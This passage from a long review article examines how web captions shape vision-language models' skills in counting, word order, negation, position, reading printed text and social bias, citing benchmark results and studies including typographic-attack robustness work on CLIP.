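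A proper test would train a model on captions written with the new instructions. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources for that, so they ran a smaller experiment on counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B, training the finished model a little further on about 26,000 examples. 9,000 came from TallyQA, a set of questions about how many objects an image shows, and the rest came from LLaVA-1.5's own data. Counting made up 39% of the mixture, the same share as in captions written with their instructions. They trained a control model on the same number of examples, all from LLaVA-1.5's data.

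| Model | Examples with counting | Counting score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B before fine-tuning | 6.0% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned on its own kind of data | 6.9% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned with counting questions | 39.0% | 54.4% |

The advantage over the control is 3.7 points, or about 19 of 507 questions, so chance could account for some of it. TallyQA also consists of questions like those in the test, so the model practised answering that kind of question as well as counting. The experiment shows that the model's architecture doesn't prevent it from counting better, but not how much a model would gain from captions that happen to give numbers.

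### The word-order account

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue instead that contrastive training does little to make a model learn how words combine, even when the captions are full of useful detail. A "bag of words" is a text treated as an unordered collection of words, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" count as the same.

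Researchers gave models an image and two captions that differed only in the order of the things they named. Most models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. When the choice was between a horse eating the grass and the grass eating a horse, the model BLIP assigned an 81% probability to the caption in which the grass eats the horse.

The researchers then shuffled the words in the captions of two standard retrieval tests, in which a model has to match texts with images. Most models' scores hardly fell. The words "horse", "grass" and "eating", in any order, usually fit only one photograph in the collection. Contrastive training involves much the same task, so a model can do well at it without learning word order. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that even when a caption mentions position or number, its other words are usually enough to identify the image.

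A rough calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose one caption in 10,000 mentions both a cat and a dog, so that a batch of 32,768 pairs has about three. If only 0.1% of those captions say which animal is on the left, a caption that puts the cat on the left will share a batch with one that puts the dog there only about once in 600 batches. In the other batches, the model can ignore "left of" without getting worse at matching captions to images. If every such caption gave the position, the opposite arrangement would appear in about four batches in five, and the model would have to tell the two apart.

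More complete captions would help under either explanation, so an improvement from them wouldn't show which is right. Researchers need to vary the captions and the loss separately, for example by replacing the contrastive loss with a generative one while keeping the captions the same. A generative model has to predict the word "left" whenever it appears in a caption, regardless of the other captions in the batch, so training penalizes it more for ignoring position.

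*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and generative training with the same data, computing power and model capacity. Generative training produced image encoders that were about as good at classification and better at tasks combining vision and language. This suggests that the loss matters, although such tasks involve much more than position or word order. In the 2023 tests by Kamath and colleagues, however, a model trained with both losses, CoCa, averaged 41.0% on position, compared with 41.8% for CLIP and 41.7% for guessing.

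### Fixing the captions or fixing the loss

Negation offers the best comparison because Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, changed the captions but kept the contrastive loss. Their benchmark, NegBench, has 79,000 examples. In one task, a model searches for images that match a request such as "a beach with no people". In another, it chooses among four captions that affirm or deny that particular objects are present. Most CLIP models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice task, and models with seven times as many parameters did no better. On one set of images, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption only affirmed something and 3% when it only denied something.

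To make training captions with negation, the researchers used a language model to propose objects that could plausibly appear in a picture but didn't. An object detector checked that they were absent, and the language model worked them into the captions. The researchers made about 30 million captions for 10 million images from Conceptual 12M and fine-tuned CLIP on them. In another version, they also trained CLIP to choose the correct caption over three wrong ones for the same image.

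| CLIP fine-tuned on | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation, plus multiple-choice training | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

The search scores give the share of searches for which the right image was among the top five results. Fine-tuning on the original captions produced two thirds of the improvement in searches with negation, so most of that improvement came from fine-tuning itself. In the multiple-choice test, however, the model trained on captions with negation scored 12.6 points higher than the one trained on the original captions with the same loss, so the lack of negation in captions was part of the problem. The multiple-choice training added another 7 points but made both kinds of search worse.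 It also used additional captions, so the gain doesn't come only from the change of loss.

CLIP may also encode more about negation than its scores suggest. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in CLIP's text representations that separates negated from ordinary captions. Alhamoud and colleagues found that representations of texts such as "a dog" and "not a dog" overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, but such a plot shows only the largest differences and could easily miss this one. Finding the direction took about 4,000 text examples and no images, and shifting CLIP's representations along it improved image searches with negation without any retraining. So CLIP's text encoder picks up the word "not", but it did not learn in training to use the word when comparing a text with an image. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) also attributes failures on negation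 partly to how models compare images and texts, not only to scarce data.

Changing the loss works well for word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with "hard negatives", wrong answers deliberately similar to the right one. They swapped words within captions and added similar images to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved from 63% to 81% at choosing which thing comes first in a relation, and from 46% to 86% at telling an MS-COCO caption from versions with the words rearranged.

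Some of these gains from hard negatives are misleading. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) shows this with two related tests. In SugarCrepe, a model must rank a correct caption, such as "The dog is chasing a cat", above a similar but wrong one. SugarCrepe++ adds a paraphrase, "The cat is being chased by a dog", which the model must also rank above the wrong caption. On captions with a replaced word, a method called DAC-LLM raised CLIP's score from 80.0% to 89.4% on SugarCrepe but lowered it from 69.5% to 53.7% on SugarCrepe++. The model had probably learned to spot the kind of edit that produces a wrong caption. NegCLIP did better than the original CLIP on both tests, so its improvement does not come only from spotting such edits.

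Neither remedy has much improved how models handle position. Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 MS-COCO examples with hard negatives and two additional losses. One loss trained CLIP to represent a caption with enough information for a language model to reconstruct other captions of the same image. The score on SugarCrepe rose from 73.2% to 87.0%, but the score on the 2023 position tests rose only from 41.0% to 43.9%, hardly better than guessing. This fits the omission account, since few MS-COCO captions mention position and the model therefore had few examples to learn it from, even with a better loss.

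In 2023, Kamath and colleagues tried supplying the text about position that captions leave out. They fine-tuned models on LAION captions that contained prepositions, on training captions about position, and on hard negatives with the prepositions switched. None of these improved the models dramatically.

The way CLIP represents images may be part of the problem. If it represented position consistently, subtracting its numbers for a mug under a table from those for a mug on a table, then adding those for a bowl under a table, would give roughly the numbers for a bowl on a table. This worked in 9% of cases for position, compared with 61% when the researchers changed the objects' colours instead. The best models in the 2023 tests belonged to a family called X-VLM, whose training includes boxes marking where things are in the image. Like Molmo's coordinates, these boxes supply information about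 position even when nobody has written "left of".

The decisive experiment would train models from scratch on ordinary and enriched captions, using each kind of loss. If omission is the main cause, enriched captions should close most of the gap under the ordinary contrastive loss. If the loss is the main cause, hard negatives or generative training should help even with ordinary captions. Existing evidence suggests that the main cause differs by skill. Learning negation requires new text and probably a better loss, handling of word order improves when the loss changes, and learning position seems to require information about where things are in the image.

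### Captions that state causes

Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* that captions also tend to leave out causal language. They searched about 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M for terms such as "because", "reason" and "lead to", and found them in 0.08%. In MS-COCO, they found them in 53 of 415,795 captions, or 0.01%. Unlike Kamath and colleagues, they report no hand-checking, so some of the expressions they counted may have nothing to do with the picture.

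Their test turns "why" questions about images into pairs of captions, such as "The woman's holding an umbrella is caused by the rain" and the same sentence with cause and effect reversed. They did this with 12 causal expressions for each of 5,458 images. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 47% and 54% on both sets of images. Guessing gives 50%, and people score 98% or more. But the same kinds of model scored 72% to 96% at recognising the objects and activities in the pictures.

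NegCLIP's detailed results show how a model can reach 50% without distinguishing cause from effect. It was right 62.5% of the time with "is due to", where the correct caption names the effect first, but only 28.5% with "result in", where the correct caption names the cause first. It apparently tended to choose captions that mention the effect first, whatever the causal words were. Fine-tuning with hard negatives made from 4,891 training questions raised its average from 50.9% to 61.5%. On questions from a dataset it hadn't trained on, the average rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

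Missing captions are a less convincing explanation for the results of generative models. Weng and colleagues also tested Vicuna, a language model that sees no images, and it scored 50.9% and 56.0%. Vicuna learned from ordinary text, which often explains causes, and knowing that umbrellas don't cause rain doesn't require a picture. Its failure therefore suggests that the test's format was part of the difficulty. The researchers asked generative models whether each caption reflected "the proper causal relationship" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Qwen3-VL, the newest model they tested, scored 42.0% and 43.7%. Scores below chance suggest a consistent preference for the wrong wording rather than just a lack of knowledge.

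### How models score in 2026

Counting clearly visible objects is now close to solved. In Alibaba Cloud's published results for its Qwen3.5 models, all six models compared score between 90.6% and 97.3% on CountBench, the benchmark that Kamath and colleagues adapted. Small models can do it too. The top score on Hugging Face's page for *Qwen3.5 9B*, a model with 9 billion parameters, is 97.2%.

*Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, offers a likely reason for the improvement in counting. Developers increasingly train general models on data made specifically for counting, and these models often match specialised counting systems when prompted to locate each object before counting. This is consistent with the view that models counted poorly because web captions often leave out number, which the new data supplies. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that data,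 because models also became larger and better at reasoning in the same years.

Models still have trouble counting objects when some are hidden. In *StateSight*, Lin (2026) asked models to count the cubes in a tower where some cubes were hidden behind others. GPT-5.5 was right 33.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 18.7%, while people averaged 68.8%. More captions with numbers in them would probably not help much, because the model has to work out a three-dimensional arrangement from the cubes it can see.

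| Skill | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting visible objects | CountBench | Six models | 90.6–97.3% |
| Counting partly hidden cubes | StateSight | GPT-5.5 | 33.3% |
| Counting | SpatialGen-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 80.0% |
| Spatial relations | SpatialGen-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 42.9% |
| Spatial relations on a screen | GUI-Primitives | Claude Opus 4.7 | 31–32% |
| Finding a target on a screen | ScreenSpot-Pro | GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% |

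How well models appear to handle position depends on the test. On SpatialGen-Bench, from *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 does far worse at spatial relations than at counting. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether models can find a point on a computer screen from its relation to other things on the screen. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeds less than a third of the time. Human annotators scored 96.9%, but they had the easier task of choosing between two candidates. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, finds 93.2% of targets in another screen test. That test doesn't isolate spatial relations, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra has overcome this weakness.

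Increasing model size helps generative models with negation more than it helped CLIP, but not steadily. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that all the model families struggled when the questions were negated. As models grew, performance first fell and then rose.

Even recent models often give the same answer to a question and its negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measures how often a model's answer changes when the question is negated. On two sets of questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 61.4% and 57.1% of the time. On four sets of questions without images, the rate was lower, between 31.6% and 55.3%. Ordinary text is full of negation, so a shortage of captions containing "not" can't be the whole reason these models get negation wrong.

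## What captions add: printed words, names and unseen facts

Online bookshops often use a book's title as the alt text for its cover. The title also appears on the cover, so a model can match the image with the text by reading, without learning anything from the illustration. It can do the same with posters, packaging and slides. Other captions add facts that appear nowhere in the picture, such as a date or a photographer's name. These additions are mostly true, but they can teach a model to ignore what an image shows or to invent details.

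### Captions that copy printed words

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured this copying in LAION-2B. They ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion images and calculated the share of each caption's distinct words that the software also found in the image. If a book cover with the words "Garden Birds" has the caption "Garden Birds hardcover book", the share is one half.

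About 55% of the images contained printed text, and a third of all images shared at least one word with their caption. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words appeared in the image in exactly the same form. The text-recognition software misreads some words, so the researchers also counted near matches, which raised the figure to 30.5%. Both counts are rough, because near matches can be coincidences and an exact match may be only a common word such as "the".

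In Conceptual 12M, whose developers did not filter with a CLIP model, the two figures were 6.2% and 16.8%. This suggests that LAION's CLIP-score filter favours copied text, though the datasets differ in other ways too. To test the filter directly, Lin and colleagues painted over printed text and recalculated the CLIP scores with one of OpenAI's models. As a control, they painted over patches whose shapes came from the text in other images.

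| Images | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without printed text | 0.322 |
| With printed text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Copied words painted over | 0.299 |
| Random patches of similar size painted over | 0.334 |
| All printed text painted over | 0.297 |
| Random patches of similar size painted over | 0.326 |

Removing the copied words lowered the average score by 0.037, while the random patches lowered it by only 0.002. The average stayed above 0.28, LAION's threshold for English, so many of these pairs would probably have passed without the words. Some scores rose when the text disappeared, because a watermark or a name on a bag can make the rest of the picture count less in CLIP's score.

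The researchers then trained small CLIP models on different selections of 3 million pairs:

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| No printed text | 22.8% | 28.2% |
| Printed text in every image | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Printed text, but no words copied | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| At least 30% of each caption copied | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| Every caption copied in full | 1.2% | 10.2% |

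Printed text in an image did little harm when the caption didn't repeat it, so most of the harm came from captions that copied the text. Captions copied entirely from the image also tend to be shorter, which may explain part of the harm.

Keeping only the image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP scores can produce a worse training set, because text printed in an image can raise its score. In one comparison, researchers selected pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 when all the printed text was removed. These pairs had an average score of 0.376, but a model trained on them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose after the removal had a lower average of 0.319, but a model trained on them reached 18.1%.

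### Scoring the picture without its words

Dropping every image whose printed text overlaps its caption would also remove useful pictures, such as a wine bottle with "vintage" on the label and the caption "vintage wine". In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) propose judging each picture with its words hidden. Software locates the text without reading it and fills each area with the average colour around it. A CLIP model then scores the masked image against the original caption. The standard version drops the lower-scoring half of the pairs. Training uses the original, unmasked images.

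| Filter | ImageNet accuracy, pool of 64 million LAION pairs | ImageNet accuracy, DataComp pool of 128 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary CLIP score | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Drop images whose text matches the caption | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 32.5% | 33.0% |

On the LAION pool, keeping the top half of pairs by ordinary CLIP score made the model slightly worse. Keeping the top half by CLIP score after masking the printed text raised accuracy by about 6 points. Both filters kept the same number of pairs, so the gain came from masking the text. On the DataComp pool, combining T-MARS with a second filter for mislabelled pairs raised accuracy further, to 33.8%.

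Maini and colleagues also sorted 500 LAION pairs into types by hand. To estimate what each type contributes, they added artificial examples of that type to a training set of 180,000 pairs and measured the change in accuracy per million pairs added.

| What matches the caption | Share of LAION sample | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, with no printed text | 46.7% | +0.23 |
| The picture, with unrelated printed text | 9.8% | +0.24 |
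| Both the picture and the printed text | 19.1% | +0.27 |
| Only the printed text | 20.7% | −0.89 |
| Nothing | 3.7% | −0.80 |

Image-caption pairs that matched only through text printed in the image did as much harm as mislabelled pairs. This is unsurprising, because the researchers made the printed-text pairs by printing captions on unrelated pictures, so each picture contradicted its caption. Real book covers seldom contradict their captions, so they may do less harm.

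T-MARS dropped 95 of the 103 pairs in the sample that matched only through printed text, the kind it was meant to remove. But it also dropped 50 of the 96 pairs in which both picture and text matched, and 76 of the 234 ordinary pictures without text.

### When a word outweighs an object

A model that relies on printed words can misidentify an object with a misleading label. In the best-known demonstration, from 2021, OpenAI's researchers attached a handwritten "iPod" label to an apple. CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, and the word "pizza" led it to identify a dog as a pizza. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, with first noticing that the model was learning to read.

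Some units inside CLIP respond to the same idea in different forms. One responds to a spider, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called such tricks typographic attacks and connected them to these units.

Web images contain few misleading printed words. If "taxi" appears in large letters, the caption probably mentions a taxi, and hardly anyone labels a clock "taxi". A contrastive model that fits such data well would therefore give "taxi" a high score even for a picture of a clock with "taxi" written on it.

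Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of conflict in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stood beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. As a control, the researchers covered the handwriting in each image with the note's colour.

| Model | Correct, word covered | Correct, word visible |
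|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large high-resolution version | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| Largest CLIP model trained on LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The visible word lowered the accuracy of 99 contrastive models by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Generative models tended to do better with a larger language model. Both LLaVA models in the table use the same image encoder, the OpenAI model in the first row, so the larger one's lead suggests that a stronger language model can partly compensate for an encoder that gives too much weight to printed words.

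Filtering also affects this weakness. A CLIP model trained on an unfiltered CommonPool collection was right 88.7% of the time with the word visible, compared with 71.2% for the same design trained on pairs from that pool with high CLIP scores. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter passes on the weakness of the OpenAI model that computes the scores. The unfiltered model may have been less affected by the words partly because it learned less overall, including less about reading.

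How easily printed words fool a model depends on more than how well it reads. Lin and colleagues found that, on plain images of single words, a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B gave the matching texts higher scores than OpenAI's CLIP did, and concluded that the LAION model had the stronger bias towards text. But on the sticky notes, OpenAI's models did much worse than the LAION ones. Scores from different CLIP models aren't directly comparable, so the sticky notes are better evidence of how much weight each model gives to a word when an object is also present.

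In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. On four sets of images with misleading words, the models named the object 46% to 62% of the time and the printed word 31% to 53% of the time.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that pass information between parts of an image. Some of these heads concentrate on printed text. Reducing their influence in one model raised its accuracy on one set of images from 53.4% to 76.2%. The model named the printed word 14.4% of the time, down from 42.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than a percentage point. CLIP had therefore also learned to recognise the objects, but the printed words were overriding that knowledge.

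Generative models proved harder to fix. On questions about images with misleading text, Gemma 3 4B scored 44%, InternVL3.5 8B 58% and Qwen3-VL 8B 70%. Disabling text-focused heads in seven such models raised their average scores by less than 2 points. The scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they don't show how often the text caused an error. These tests didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more resistant.

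A model shouldn't ignore printed text completely, because users sometimes want the model to read it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes instructions. Telling the encoder to ignore text made it more robust to misleading stickers, and a different instruction can make it represent the words instead.

### Copied captions teach reading

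Captions that harm object recognition can help a model read signs and packaging. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions, on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs from LAION. They then fine-tuned and tested each version on a range of tasks, only some of which require reading.

| Pairs in first stage of training | Questions that require reading | Captions that require reading | Ordinary questions | Ordinary captions |
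|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 15.4% | 53.7 | 71.1% | 115.6 |
| No printed text | 13.7% | 41.5 | 71.2% | 116.2 |
| Printed text in every image | 19.1% | 92.1 | 68.9% | 108.9 |
| CLIP score falls by at least 0.2 without the text | 21.1% | 94.4 | 66.0% | 98.7 |
| CLIP score falls by at least 0.3 without the text | 18.4% | 91.1 | 64.2% | 95.3 |

The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Training on printed text raised the score for captions that require reading from 53.7 to 92.1 and lowered the score for ordinary captions by about 7 points. But training on the most text-dominated selection gave worse results than the previous one on all four tasks, so a model needs pictures as well as words to learn to read well.

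Lin and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION pairs after removing images with detectable text. Its scores for plain images of words were about half those of OpenAI's CLIP, but it reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model. OpenAI trained on nearly four times as many pairs, so the difference can't be attributed to the missing text.

### Facts that the picture does not show

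Captions also give places, dates, prices and photographers' names, or describe a view as stunning. A model can't learn these facts from the image unless they are printed in it.

A true caption can still teach a generative model to make false statements about other pictures. Press captions name the city when the writer knows it and almost never say that the city is unknown. Once a model has written "trains in", it has to continue with a place. If it picks the most likely one, it will name the city that appears most often in captions of similar pictures, even if nothing in the new picture indicates that city.

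In *Clue*, Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020) measured how much of this material appears in captions. Two linguistics students sorted 5,000 captions from the Conceptual Captions dataset, and 5,000 generated by five leading models in a captioning contest on that dataset, into categories that could overlap. "Visible" captions identify what the picture shows. "Meta" captions describe how the photograph came about, including when, where or how someone took it.

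| Category | Web captions | Model captions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Meta | 24.6% | 58.9% |
| Irrelevant | About 3% | About 17% |

The students also marked which Meta captions said when, where or how. By their figures, about 7% of all the web captions said where the photograph was taken, compared with 24% of the model captions. For when it was taken, the shares were 8% and 13%. Opinions and background stories were less common in the model captions than in the web captions, so the models did not copy all of the web writers' habits equally.

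Some of the increase comes from details a model can often see rather than invented ones, since "Meta" includes "close-up" and "in the city". The two groups of captions also described different photographs, which may explain some of the gap. But the rise in irrelevant captions suggests that the models often wrote things that didn't fit the photographs. The web figures probably also understate how much unseen information raw alt text contains, because Conceptual Captions replaces names and leaves out dates and most locations.

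The mix of caption types depends on the publisher. Captions from Getty Images, a photo agency, were mostly Visible and Meta, while those from the *Daily Mail*, a newspaper, mostly told stories. A model trained on all these captions without labels for their purpose can't determine which kind a user wants, so Alikhani and colleagues trained a captioning model with the category as an extra input. For a showjumping photograph, the model produced "horse and rider jumping a fence" as the Visible caption, added "during a race" for the Meta caption, and produced "the most beautiful horse in the world" as the subjective one. The extra input improved the rate of good Visible captions by around 30%.

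Chandu, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Large-Scale Image Captioning from Alt-text Data using Content Selection Models*, tested a method that first predicts the nouns and verbs for a picture, then writes a caption from those words and the image. A model trained directly on Conceptual Captions described a field of tulips as "spring is in the air", and for another picture it mentioned posters and a wedding that weren't there. For the tulips, the new method predicted "tulip field" and then wrote "pink tulips in a field".

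On 1,000 photographs, the number of captions that told a story about unseen circumstances fell from 129 to 108, Meta captions fell from 245 to 226, and Visible captions rose from 605 to 640. These changes are modest, and a classifier rather than a person sorted the captions. Human raters gave stronger support, preferring the new caption for 39.3% of the images and the old one for 28.3%. The advantage disappeared when the first stage produced a full caption instead of selected words, so the benefit came from choosing the content words rather than simply from having a second stage.

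The new model's CIDEr score was 0.99, compared with 1.00 for the old one. CIDEr compares captions with alt text from the same dataset, so "spring is in the air" can score well if a web author wrote something similar. A developer who relied on this score would have missed the improvement that people saw.

Models can invent details even when their training captions don't come from the web. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that models named absent objects on MS-COCO, which contains no web captions. The models that did this more often tended to make mistakes based on which words usually go together. Alikhani and colleagues credit the size of Conceptual Captions with greatly reducing invented objects, but say that its varied text introduced invented context instead. Cleaner captions can remove one source of false details, but a model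 can still invent others.

### Names that a model can learn to see

Some facts that a caption adds can be inferred from visible details, even if an ordinary viewer wouldn't notice them. The runner's photograph may contain nothing to show that it was taken on a Tuesday, but the bridge behind her could show that it was taken in Basel. A description written for someone who can't see the picture might mention only "a stone bridge over a river", which wouldn't teach the model which bridge it is.

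The contrastive loss can separate the two kinds of fact. "Tuesday" is about as common beside one picture as another, so it doesn't affect the ideal score. If "San Francisco" appears in 0.1% of captions overall but in 20% of those beside pictures of a certain hill, it is 200 times as common there, which raises the ideal score. An ideal contrastive model would therefore learn the place and ignore the day, while a generative model would learn to write both.

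OpenAI reports that CLIP can locate photographs to the level of a city and even a neighbourhood. In an informal test on researchers' own photographs, it could often identify San Francisco as the location, and sometimes the Twin Peaks area. Captions that said only "houses on a hill" could not have supplied this kind of knowledge.

The evidence for species is broader. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are animals, mostly particular species or breeds. A model that got all of them wrong could score no more than about 60%, yet the best model in DataComp's filtering tests reached 79.2% after training on alt text, without ImageNet's labels. It must have learned to match many animals with their specific names. Captions no more specific than "a small brown bird" would not have taught it those names. CLIP models do worse on rarely named animals, such as the tropical kingbird.

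A logo or name on a bottle often distinguishes one product from another, so recognising a product is difficult to separate from reading its label. OpenAI also found units in CLIP that respond to famous people and to particular styles of art. Recognising a style is easier than naming an individual painting, so the style units are only weak evidence that CLIP has learned to identify specific artworks.

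## How captions describe people and places

People are more likely to mention a nurse's gender if the nurse is a man. This is an example of marking, the habit of naming a trait only when it departs from what the writer expects. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks et al., 2018) gives "male nurse" and "green banana" as examples of combinations that people report more often than they occur. When the subject is a person, marking affects whom a model treats as typical.

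### Babies in Flickr30K

Flickr30K is a collection of over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by online workers. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) made an early count of how often these descriptions mention race or ethnicity. He sorted by eye all 697 images with the word "baby" in a description and searched the descriptions for phrases like "Asian baby" and "white baby".

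| Baby in the picture | Images | Images with a mention of race or skin colour | Share of all descriptions with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 4.4% |

White babies appear in 83% of these pictures but account for only 23% of the descriptions that mention race. Twelve images are too few for precise rates, and some of the Asian mentions refer to the baby's mother. Still, descriptions mention race for 7 of the 102 images of other babies and 5 of the 504 images of white babies, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

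Workers also wrote things they could not have known from the pictures. One photograph shows a young woman facing a bald man with crossed arms, and only one of its five descriptions says no more than that. Two of the others say that her boss is scolding or criticising her. Elsewhere, workers called older people near children their parents, and called dark-skinned people "African-American" wherever the photograph was taken. Van Miltenburg worries more when such guesses agree than when they vary, because the error is systematic if, for example, most writers who see a man and a woman assume that the man is the boss.

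### Ten tags for a plain portrait

To remove the differences in setting found in everyday photographs, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues used 597 portraits of people in the same grey T-shirt, against the same white background, with neutral expressions (*How Do We Talk About Other People?*, 2019). The sitters had reported their own race and gender. Workers in India and the United States described each portrait with ten words or two-word phrases. The table shows how often at least one of the ten referred to race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

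| Person in the portrait | Workers in India | Workers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 29% | 39% |
| White woman | 30% | 28% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| Latina woman | 29% | 39% |
| Black man | 44% | 42% |
| Black woman | 35% | 40% |
| Asian man | 51% | 58% |
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |

Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that workers treat white people as the default. Their figures support this strongly for Asian people and less clearly for other groups. American workers mentioned race only 3 points more often for Black men than for white men, and less often for Latino men than for either. Workers also mentioned Asian women's gender and age less often than those of most other groups, and the shape of their features more often.

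These rates allow a rough estimate of how marking affects a contrastive model. American workers left race out of 72% of their descriptions of white women and 38% of their descriptions of Asian women, so a description without race is about 1.9 times as common for a white woman's portrait as for an Asian woman's. The ideal contrastive score rises with that frequency, so a model trained on such text would tend to rank white women higher in a search that doesn't mention race. The effect depends heavily on how often people mention race. At the rates for babies in Flickr30K, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.04 between white and Black babies.

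Descriptions also varied with the describer's country. Americans mentioned emotions in 36% of descriptions and Indians in 26%, while Indians more often made judgements such as "beautiful". Van Miltenburg suggests training on descriptions from several cultures, so that models give less weight to features that only one country's writers notice. That might help with words like "African-American", but it would not have evened out the mentions of race here, because workers in both countries mentioned race most often for Asian sitters.

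### What captioning models reproduced

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, studied how these habits carry over from captions to models. They had online workers judge the skin colour and gender of 28,315 people in MS-COCO photographs. People with lighter skin were 7.5 times as common as people with darker skin.

Caption writers used a racial term for an estimated 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, an 18-fold difference. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race, so even these rare mentions often served to tell two people apart.

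Gender has the opposite problem, because caption writers state it readily. Earlier researchers had labelled 5,413 of these images as showing a man or a woman based on the words in the captions. Zhao and colleagues could not reliably assign a single gender from the picture for 32.3% of them. Some showed several people, and in others the person was too small to judge.

They then examined captions from six models trained on MS-COCO. Five never used a racial term. The rarity of these terms in the training captions can't fully explain this, because one of the five never wrote "Japanese", which occurs 69 times in those captions, but wrote "soaked", which occurs 61 times, in six captions. The sixth model used racial or cultural terms in 14 captions, and in 10 of those cases no human caption for the image had used one. It described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians", and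 mentioned a Mexican restaurant in its caption for a picture of a farmers' market. Fourteen captions are very few, but they suggest that a model can learn such words without learning when they apply.

Less obvious differences were more common. The researchers matched photographs of darker-skinned people with photographs of lighter-skinned people in similar scenes. They then tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups apart from 100 common words in the captions, excluding racial terms. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 61.8 on human captions and between 62.8 and 68.0 on the models' captions. One difference, harmless in itself, was a preference for "road" over "street" in captions of darker-skinned people.

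Zhao and colleagues warn that bias appears to be growing as models advance, but their evidence for a trend is weak. The margins of error overlap, and the one model also trained on a larger collection of image-text pairs scored lower on bias than the simplest of the six models.

Some of the imbalance is in the photographs themselves, so changing the captions would not remove it. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes each appear with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people, although lighter-skinned people appear in only about 7 times as many images overall.

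### Ordinary searches in LAION-400M

LAION-400M contains a good deal of alt text from pornographic websites. The people who write this text want to attract visitors, unlike paid annotators, who are instructed to describe the picture.

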